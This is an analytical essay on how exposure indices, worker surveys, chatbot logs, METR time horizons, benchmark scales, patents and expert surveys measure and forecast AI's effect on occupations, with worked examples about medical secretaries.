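Defenders of the exposure indices can object that surveys of use are the wrong test of what AI can do, because workers may have good reasons not to use a tool that would help them. Language models can clearly edit text, yet in a survey by Bick and colleagues, only 45.1% of American workers who edit written materials said they regularly used AI for it. Fewer than 3% of the detailed tasks in the survey had an adoption rate above 50%, so if low use showed that AI couldn't do a task, it would be incapable of almost all of them.

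But if an index's defenders can blame every low usage figure on reluctant workers, no usage survey could ever show that the raters overestimated what AI can do.

### When the gain exceeds the cost

In the model by Bick and colleagues, a worker uses AI for a task if the productivity gain is larger than that worker's cost of adopting it. The gain is the same for everyone who does the task, but the cost varies, so adoption is the share of workers whose cost is below the gain.

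The table applies the rule to three of a medical secretary's tasks, using invented numbers. Gains and costs are percentages of what a worker produces without AI, and costs are spread evenly over each range.

| Task | Gain from AI | Range of costs | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient leaflets | 60% | 0 to 100% | 60% |
| Referral letters | 60% | 40 to 140% | 20% |
| Booking appointments | 20% | 0 to 100% | 20% |

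AI helps as much with referral letters as with leaflets, with a gain of 60% for each. But the letters contain confidential records, which adds 40 percentage points to every secretary's cost of using AI. Only the fifth of secretaries whose total cost is between 40% and 60% use AI for the letters. The gain for booking appointments is only 20%, but a fifth of secretaries use AI for that too. Someone who knew only that 20% of secretaries used AI for a task couldn't tell whether the gain was 20% or 60%.

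Bick and colleagues divide the barriers to using AI into those that come with the task, such as confidentiality; those that come with the person, such as weak computer skills; and a remainder specific to a particular person doing a particular task. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, emphasise that supervising an AI tool takes up a worker's time and attention. A medical secretary who has to check every dose in a letter may save little time by having AI write it.

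The cost of using AI depends partly on how well it does the task. If the AI made fewer mistakes, the secretary could check less and the clinic would have less reason to worry about liability. Low use is therefore some evidence about how well AI does the task when it results from the need for checking, but not when it results from a blanket ban on chatbots.

AI may also become easier for workers to use as they gain experience, even if the AI itself stays the same. In the American survey, workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation, or about 9% more. Early users may just be keener on AI, so Bick and colleagues also looked at workers whose other tasks were ones people often use AI for. They estimated that a 10-point rise in AI use on a worker's other tasks raises use on the remaining task by 5 to 7 points. The estimate became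 too imprecise to be useful when they compared only workers in the same detailed occupation, whose tasks are very similar. Learning is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. If it is correct, AI use will keep rising for some tasks even if AI stops improving.

### Medical secretaries, receptionists and repairers

To find the occupations that fit an index worst, Bick and colleagues drew the best-fitting line between adoption and ζ, the *GPTs are GPTs* score that gives full credit for added software. These are some of the largest gaps:

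| Occupation | Workers using AI | Expected from ζ |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Medical secretaries | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 49.0% | 20.6% |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
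| Computer and office machine repairers | 75.7% | 36.0% |

The expected figures depend on how much AI the whole workforce was using in 2025 and 2026, and are not forecasts by the people who built the index. Four occupations share an expected figure of 61.0%, presumably because the raters considered all of their tasks exposed. If so, no occupation could have a higher expected figure. Computer research scientists, 87.3% of whom use AI, would then exceed theirs however well the raters had judged their work.

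Privacy and liability are plausible reasons for the low use among medical secretaries. Several of the tasks with the largest shortfalls involve patients or legal rules. Only 4.9% of workers who prescribe treatments use AI for that task, compared with an expected 25.5%. Among workers who check documents for accuracy or compliance, 7.9% use AI to do so, compared with an expected 27.6%.

Privacy is a weaker explanation for the largest shortfall, which is in operating communications equipment (3.6% compared with 27.5%). Bick and colleagues suggest that AI might help here only after an employer has bought new equipment or reorganised the work. A system that answers the phone could save a receptionist hours, but a receptionist usually can't decide to install one. The raters may also have overestimated what AI could do for someone at a switchboard.

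Autonomy may explain some of the high figures. Bick and colleagues argue that workers with latitude in how they do their jobs find uses that the scores did not predict. They also argue that repairers and special education teachers have to look up information, plan and communicate. Autonomy fits teachers well, but it is harder to believe that laundry workers have unusual freedom. The survey has little direct data on workplace rules or workers' freedom, so although the gaps suggest privacy and autonomy as explanations, the researchers did not test them.

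Chance matters more for rare occupations. An occupation with 1% of the workforce would have about 140 respondents in the survey, so an adoption rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Customer service representatives are more common than that, so chance can't explain their gap of 31 points. Computer repairers are much rarer, and if the survey reached only the minimum of 20, their 75.7% would have a margin of about 19 points. That is only half of their gap, but a list of the most extreme occupations will tend to include those with the largest chance errors. Some of the "repairers" may also work in general computer support.

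### Comparative advantage in Germany

In *Beyond Exposure*, Ilse Lindenlaub and her co-authors argue that adoption depends both on whether AI can do a task and on whether it is profitable compared with a particular worker. In their 2024 survey of German employees, exposure alone accounted for 14% of the variation in AI use across occupations.

Suppose a clinic pays its secretaries €20 an hour. One writes four letters an hour, so each costs €5. An AI draft costs €1 and takes nine minutes to check, which adds €3, so using AI saves the clinic €1 a letter. A faster colleague writes six letters an hour, at €3.33 each, so using AI for those letters would cost more. If patient records required secure software that added €2 a letter, using AI would cost more for both secretaries' letters, even though the AI drafts would be equally good in every case.

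The researchers built an index that combines exposure with workers' productivity relative to their pay and with the cost of using AI for each task. It accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI use across occupations, and its results differ substantially from those based on exposure alone for about 30% of workers.

This large improvement needs careful interpretation because the researchers inferred the costs of using AI from adoption itself. If few people use AI for a task that looks profitable, the model assigns the task a high cost, so including that cost brings the index closer to actual use. At the extreme, someone could choose a separate cost for every occupation and match adoption perfectly without learning anything.

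The German index is less flexible than that because it assigns costs to tasks, and occupations share tasks. A cost that fits secretaries also has to fit other clerks reasonably well. But the 60% measures fit, not forecasting success, unless the costs were estimated from different workers or an earlier year than the adoption they explain.

Inferred costs also can't show whether the exposure scores were right about capability. If raters had overestimated AI's ability to write referral letters, few secretaries would use it for that, and the model could attribute the low use to high costs, just as it would if the tool were useful but expensive.

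### Why chat logs disagree

AI companies can see what people ask their systems to do, but their chat logs contain no information about people who don't use AI. The logs show each task's share of conversations, which depends on how many people do the task and how many chats each use takes, as well as on the adoption rate.

Suppose 1,000 people write reports, 100 people write contracts, and 30% of each group use AI. If each user has one chat, reports will appear ten times as often as contracts, even though the adoption rates are equal. The counts also depend on how a chat is defined. In the data that Bick and colleagues compared, OpenAI counted each message to ChatGPT separately, while Anthropic and Microsoft counted whole conversations with Claude and Copilot.

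Bick and colleagues calculated how AI use was divided among 332 types of task in the survey and on each platform:

| Sources compared | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |

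The ordinary correlations are all below 0.4, but the rank correlations are higher because a few very large categories affect them less. Editing makes up 15.1% of use in the ChatGPT data and 0.1% in the survey. Gathering information makes up 23.2% of Copilot use and 0.5% in the survey. So the ranking of tasks is moderately similar across platforms, but each task's share of use is not.

These categories are so large partly because the programs that sort chats rarely have information about the user's occupation. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists editing, so many of the chats sorted under editing probably belong to other tasks, such as drafting legal documents.

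Broader categories remove only some of the disagreement. With nine categories instead of 332, the correlation between ChatGPT and Claude rises to 0.94, but the one between Claude and Copilot is still only 0.04.

Estimates of how much of a job people use AI for can also vary widely depending on the logs used. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that 0.4% of occupations had AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks. An earlier study of Claude conversations put the figure at 4%.

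### Anthropic's observed exposure

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined chat logs with the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* into a measure they call observed exposure. A task counts as covered if the raters thought AI could speed it up and the task appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by the time they take.

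Suppose a medical secretary spends 30% of the day on letters that Claude writes automatically, 20% on leaflets written with Claude's help, and the rest on tasks that don't appear in the logs. The secretary's observed exposure is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

For computing and mathematical occupations, the ratings alone give an average of 94%, but observed exposure is 33%. Anthropic describes this gap as AI being far from its theoretical capability. However, the 94% is an exposure score based on opinions from 2023, and it includes partial credit for software that nobody had yet built. Overestimates by the raters could explain some of the gap.

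The logs are of little use for correcting the ratings. The raters classed authorising drug refills as fully exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory have not seen Claude do this, but they still think the rating is correct because AI could in theory speed up the task. They may be right, but they did not count the task's absence from the logs as evidence against the rating. Observed exposure also cannot reveal tasks that the raters wrongly classed as unexposed, because it leaves out every task with that rating.

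Anthropic reports some evidence in favour of the ratings. Tasks that raters thought a chatbot alone could speed up make up only about 15% of all tasks but 68% of Claude use. Tasks rated as unexposed account for just 3% of use. But a program that sorts many requests under headings such as editing will tend to overcount the tasks that raters found easiest for a chatbot. In the American survey, which avoids this problem, the share of tasks that raters thought a chatbot alone could speed up was a poor predictor of use.

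Customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure of any occupation, and data entry keyers are also near the top, with 67% coverage. Yet only 30.1% of the representatives and 26.7% of the keyers in the survey used AI, about half the share expected from ζ. Both sources could be right, because a company can connect Claude to its own software to answer customers or read forms without an employee using it. A survey of workers may therefore find little use in the jobs where AI does the most on its own. It will also miss workers who have left the occupation because AI replaced them.

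### Each platform has its own users

*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) examines how far measures like observed exposure depend on who uses a platform. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American employment, but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of use through business software. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations.

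These figures may exaggerate the differences between users and the workforce, because some of the apparent programmers could be accountants asking for a short script. But Yin and Ogut also found that the platform measures agreed poorly with the AI use that workers reported in the American survey, with no rank correlation above 0.41.

The rankings also change over time. Between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, 14 months apart, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute this mainly to changes in who was using Claude, noting that Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code during that period. Claude also improved in that time, so a forecaster can't tell from the logs alone how much of the change came from new users and how much from new abilities.

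Yin and Ogut tested whether the choice of platform affects conclusions about jobs by recalculating observed exposure with different sets of conversations and keeping everything else the same. Higher exposure was associated with lower employment after 2022 when they used consumer conversations. When they used data from business software instead, the estimated association was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

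Massenkoff and McCrory cited government job projections as partial support for their measure. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point rise in observed exposure, a relationship they call slight. Yin and Ogut used workers' own reports of AI use instead and found the opposite relationship, with projected growth 1.67 points higher for each standard deviation increase in use.

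Yin and Ogut recommend weighting conversations to match the workforce. This moves statistical assistants down 340 places and puts customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers at the top. It reduces the influence of Claude's particular users, but it also gives more weight to occupations that employ more people, even though the number of cashiers doesn't affect what AI can do for one cashier.

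### High use of a tool that works badly

Even perfect data on use would not show that AI does a task well. Bick and colleagues asked workers which activities they regularly used AI for, not whether the results were good. Someone who has AI write a whole referral letter counts the same as someone who asks it for an opening sentence.

Workers can also misjudge how much they gain from using AI. Reading documents to gather technical information had the highest adoption rate of any task in the survey, at 61.3%. A person who reads an AI summary instead of the document may never find out what the summary left out. Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, but in METR's study, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests.

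High use doesn't confirm an exposure label either. The raters considered a task exposed if AI could halve the time it takes, which is a 100% gain in productivity. In the medical secretary example, a 60% productivity gain on leaflets would cut the time by only 37.5%. Raters who knew this would have to label the task unexposed, even though 60% of secretaries use AI for it.

The January *Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) measures success separately from use by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. This is better than counting conversations, but a transcript usually ends before the work is put to use, for example before a doctor reads a letter written with Claude's help. AI judges have also rated freelance projects much more generously than people have.

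Anthropic began surveying Claude users in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that these users thought AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggested. They know their jobs better than the 2023 raters did, but they chose to use Claude, and their answers are still opinions about what AI can do.

### What adoption data can refute

Adoption data can show that a forecast of adoption was wrong. For example, a prediction based on ζ that most medical secretaries would be using AI by 2026 would have been wrong, whatever the reason for the low use.

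Low use is evidence about capability when the other barriers are small. Researchers could look at people who already use AI for much of their work, handle no confidential data and can choose their own tools. If these people still avoid AI for a task that raters considered easy for AI, the rating is probably too high. The American survey records which tasks each person uses AI for, so it would provide part of the data for this comparison. Researchers would need to add questions about workplace rules.

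High use of AI for a task that raters dismissed is stronger evidence of a rating error than low use for a task they rated highly, because people have little reason to keep using a tool that doesn't help them. Among workers who obtain formal documentation or authorisation, 45.5% use AI for it, compared with 9.3% expected from the ratings. Chatbots can help people fill in forms and write applications, so the raters probably rated this task too low. Among workers who position tools or equipment, 34.1% use AI for it, compared with an expected 9.2%. It is much less clear how a chatbot helps with that task, so a researcher should ask those workers what they use it for before concluding that AI can do it.

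## Can any of these indices say when a capability will arrive?

Even an index that ranked every occupation correctly would not show when a capability will arrive. To predict a date, a forecaster needs a measure that rises as AI improves, an estimate of how fast it rises, and the level at which an AI system could do the work in question. Most text-based indices provide none of these.

### Why a ranking contains no dates

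Webb's index can't show when a capability will arrive because its scores are built from shares, c/C, where c is the count for one word pair and C is the count for all pairs. If every count doubles, the share becomes 2c/2C, which still equals c/C. General progress in AI therefore cancels out of the scores, though it is what a forecaster most needs to measure.

Given the same patents, a medical secretary's score in 2020 would be identical whether AI could write a clinic's referral letters by 2022 or not until 2045. The score therefore gives no reason to think either date more likely. Webb himself cautioned that his results covered only the applications that inventors had patented to date.

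Counting patents instead of taking shares would remove the cancellation, but the counts would still need a threshold. The simplest threshold is the first AI patent that matches an occupation's tasks. RAND (2023) followed patents over time and found that nearly all US occupations had some exposure to AI patents by 2020. By that threshold, AI had already arrived in almost every occupation, including those where hardly anyone could have used it. A forecaster could set a higher threshold, but nobody knows how many patents correspond to a working system.

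### Measures with a time axis

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the best-known successes in AI forecasting. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in their 1995 textbook. By extending the line, they correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Unlike Webb's index, chess ratings put people and programs on the same scale, showed decades of steady improvement, and provided a threshold in Kasparov's rating. It also helped that the forecast looked only two years ahead.

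Few kinds of work have anything like a chess rating. METR, the group that had software maintainers review AI-written code, instead uses the time a task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times.

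METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a b of 1 would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

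The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI system works on it. When agents complete a task, they usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third.

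METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, which begins in 2019, and every 130.8 days since 2023. With a doubling time, a forecaster can calculate a date:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(length needed / current horizon)

Going from a 4-hour horizon to a 32-hour one takes three doublings, or about 13 months at the faster rate and 19 months at the slower one.

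### What an 18-month delay costs

METR's trend also gives a rough idea of how much AI changes before anyone outside a company can read its patent applications. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the inventor first files it. If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(18/d) during those 18 months. The delay is often longer for an index that uses only granted patents.

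| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.9 times | About 6 hours |
| 196.5 days (METR, whole record) | 6.9 times | About 7 hours |
| 130.8 days (METR, since 2023) | 18.2 times | About 18 hours |
| 4 months | 22.6 times | About 23 hours |

At METR's more recent rate, the newest published patent applications were filed when AI could handle software tasks only about one eighteenth as long as it can now.

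That doesn't mean AI has become eighteen times more capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

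The 18-month delay before a patent application is published matters less if an invention takes years to become a working product. When inventors file L months before a system works, the public gets L − 18 months of warning. That is three and a half years for a robot that reaches factories five years after the first filing. The public gets no warning of a software technique that a company can use within a year of filing.

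The transformer, the design behind today's language models, shows how little warning a software patent can give. Google first filed for a patent on it in May 2017, so under the 18-month rule the application was due to be published in November 2018. By then Google's researchers had described the design in a well-known paper, and OpenAI and Google had used it to build the first GPT model and BERT. A search for "neural network" would find the patent, which is called "Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks". But a program like Webb's would probably have extracted nothing from that title, because it contains no verb with an object.

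Research papers avoid most of this delay because scientists often post them as soon as they are finished. The transformer paper came out within weeks of the first patent filing. But a reader in 2017 would still have had to recognise that a paper about machine translation mattered for referral letters.

### A backtest from 2020

When Gruetzemacher and his co-authors asked experts what research on AI forecasting should prioritize, checking old forecasts against events was among the top answers. Webb's index is now old enough for a small check of this kind.

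A reader in 2020 had the patent titles and Webb's account of three constraints on AI. AI needed data to learn from, a goal that a computer could measure, and some means of acting. The table compares the titles and the constraints with what happened in five kinds of work. Webb did not apply his constraints to these five cases, so the third column is a judgement made in hindsight.

| Kind of work | AI patent titles | Webb's constraints | Dated evidence of capability |
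|---|---|---|---|
| Reading medical images | Favourable: "detect" and "identify" were leading verbs | Satisfied | April 2018: US regulators authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image |
| Controlling a plant | Favourable: power plant operators scored high | Satisfied where a plant has sensors and automatic valves | Early 2022: an AI system ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days |
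| Writing | Missing from the leading verbs | No agreed measure of good writing | May 2020: readers could barely tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones |
| Programming | Missing from the leading verbs | Satisfied: plenty of public code, and tests to run on it | July 2021: OpenAI's Codex solved 29% of a set of short problems at the first attempt |
| Mathematics | Missing from the leading verbs | Mostly satisfied: computers can check answers and formal proofs | July 2025: systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems |

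The patent titles pointed to two of the five. Brookings also put programmers among the most affected workers, which could generously count as a third success. But the Brookings argument about prediction would apply just as well to almost any office job.

Even the two successes are weak evidence of foresight. American regulators had authorised the eye-disease system almost two years before Webb revised his paper, so the patents described something that already worked. Plant control is slightly better evidence. Google had let an AI system run its data centres' cooling in 2018, but controlling the chemical plant came later and was harder.

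A reader of the patent titles would not have expected a model to write short news articles that pass for human work, but OpenAI published results showing that GPT-3 could do so only about four months after Webb's revision. In OpenAI's test, people correctly guessed whether a person or the model had written an article only 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Passing for a human-written article is a lower standard than getting every dose right in a referral letter.

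Webb's constraints did better, fitting four of the five cases. They failed on writing because developers found a substitute for the missing goal. A language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text, and a computer can score those predictions without a definition of good writing.

A measurable goal still seems to matter. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on METR's November update. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical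 arguments.

A forecaster who trusted the constraints in 2020 would therefore have had a reasonable idea of where to expect progress. But programming and mathematics satisfied them about equally well, so the constraints gave no reason to expect useful programming assistants several years before AI could solve olympiad problems at a gold-medal level.

Hindsight affects the test in two ways. Three of the five cases are famous successes of language models, which anyone choosing examples in 2026 is likely to think of. Someone who took five common word pairs from the patent titles in 2020, such as recognising faces or detecting abnormalities, would probably have counted five successes. AI also succeeded in all five cases, so the test can't reveal false alarms, where patents pointed to work that AI still can't do.

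A fairer version would draw word pairs and job tasks at random, and have each capability dated by judges who don't know the scores. It would also need far more than five cases, because even in a random sample, two successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

### How well METR's trend has held up

METR's trend has a better record, though its forecasts have tended to be too low. The forum essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives one forecaster's predictions for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, but the forecaster guessed 24, with a range from about 15 to 40, to allow for a possible recent acceleration. METR then added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

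More than ten months were left, so even the slower doubling time would have raised the estimate from 12 hours to about 36 by the end of the year, and the faster one to about 63. The forecaster warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because METR had very few long tasks and had often estimated how long they would take people instead of timing anyone. Still, a forecast based on the long-run trend was clearly going to be too low.

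By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A trend is hard to check once the test runs out of difficult tasks. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But the full title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

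The doubling time is more dependable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent rate a forecast date would move by about five months, which is tolerable for many purposes.

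Applying the trend to ordinary work introduces a much larger error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam uses the 80% horizon, the length of task at which AI succeeds four times out of five. For the best models in September 2026, he puts the extrapolated horizon at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

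Part of the gap exists because Naam compares the best models available with whatever OpenAI was using. When he compares like with like, the ratio falls to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. His figures for the METR side are also conversions from benchmark scores, not measurements by METR.

METR would expect some of what remains. It says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. The people who set METR's task lengths also start each task without background knowledge. An employee who knows the code may finish the same job in a fraction of the time, which would make it count as a shorter task.

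Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. This could matter a great deal at the 80% level. If 15% of tasks were impossible, AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks.

If the gap were constant, forecasters could still use the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so they could add roughly 22 months to each date. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If he is right, no fixed correction will work. His evidence covers only four months at one company, though it does come from real work.

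### One scale for many benchmarks

METR's trend covers mostly software. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a broader measure by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

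score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope, α, is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models that took different tests can still be compared because overlapping results link them, much as two chess players who have never played each other can be compared through common opponents.

The calculation uses no dates, yet the capability of the best models rises in a fairly straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-5 is at 2.65 and the original GPT-4 is at 1.60. At that rate, on a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 3 where the best model scores 50% today, the expected score would be about 84% after one year and 96% after two.

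Ho and colleagues extended the line to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4. They found that capability on this scale predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. By that relationship, their forecast corresponds to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that range is more than eleven times the bottom, a gap of about 15 months of progress at METR's recent rate.

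Ho and colleagues tested the method by forecasting the following year as if it were September 2024, and the forecast was slightly too low. They deliberately chose a difficult starting point because OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, account for every later advance at the frontier in the data. The small error is encouraging, although the researchers already knew the outcome.

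A forecast from a few months earlier might have done worse. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend whose slope could change once, the change came in about April 2024, and the annual gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69. Someone using the old rate would have expected about half the progress that followed. Epoch AI reports a similar contrast on its current version of the scale, with gains of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models and 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

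METR's data appear to confirm the acceleration, though they are not fully independent of the combined scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration of 90% on the combined scale, starting in April 2024, and 40% on METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. Both measures rely heavily on problems with checkable answers, which developers can most easily train models to solve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* acknowledges that tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

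The scale also doesn't show how capable a model must be to do a particular job. To find out for a clinic's referral letters, for example, somebody would have to test several models on such letters and estimate the difficulty from their scores. Even then, one number can't reflect every strength and weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their difficulty estimates are too high for the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on those yet. If so, forecasts of when models will do well on them would tend to be too late.

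### Asking the experts

Surveys have no such restriction, because researchers can ask when AI will reach any capability. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 and published the results in 2018 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median respondent expected AI to translate languages as well as an amateur by 2024 and to write high-school essays by 2026. The translation forecast was roughly right. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, about three years before the forecast date.

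Other answers were much further off. The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, and AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, in about 34 years. No robot met the laundry standard in 2022. By 2026, with 24 of the 34 years left, AI was helping to solve long-open mathematical problems. The experts got both the dates and the order wrong, and a text-based index built on their opinions in 2016 would have contained the same errors.

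Small changes in a question can also move the answer by decades. In a larger survey in 2023, Grace and her co-authors asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close.

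The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the 2060 date in the previous year's survey. Such a large revision within a year suggests that the 2060 date had little solid evidence behind it, although ChatGPT had appeared between the surveys and experts ought to change their minds when AI surprises them.

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors thought that most past attempts to forecast AI had been ineffective, perhaps because their targets were much vaguer than a chess rating. The 2016 survey partly supports them, since its forecasts for specific tasks can be checked, but nobody can yet check a forecast about all human work.

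### Has a change in the text ever come first?

An index could still help with timing if it changed before capabilities did. *The Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) makes roughly this case for patents. It argues that business surveys of automation are infrequent and open to bias, and that patents are a more objective way to find systems that are "poised for construction and commercialization".

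The yearly index by Engberg and colleagues can't provide advance warning in its present form, because it rises after AI has done better on a benchmark. They describe it as backward-looking and suggest that others could adapt the model to test future scenarios. The user would have to assume a rate of progress for each scenario, so any predicted date would depend on that assumption. Repeating task ratings every year doesn't solve the problem either, because the scores depend on which model does the rating.

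Language is the clearest test of whether changes in text can show when a capability will arrive, and neither the documents about benchmarks nor the annual patent counts showed in advance that chatbots were coming.

The historical work by Kogan and his co-authors is more favourable to patents, because the patent text changed before employment did. But the work did not measure capability, and they could identify the breakthroughs only with hindsight.

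No published test appears to show that changes in a text-based index predict when AI will be able to do particular tasks. Such a test would use each patent or paper only from the day it became public, and would measure AI on the same tasks every year. To pass, the index would have to predict each year's improvement better than the previous year's improvement does. Without that comparison, almost any index would seem to work, because AI patents, papers and test scores have all been rising for years.
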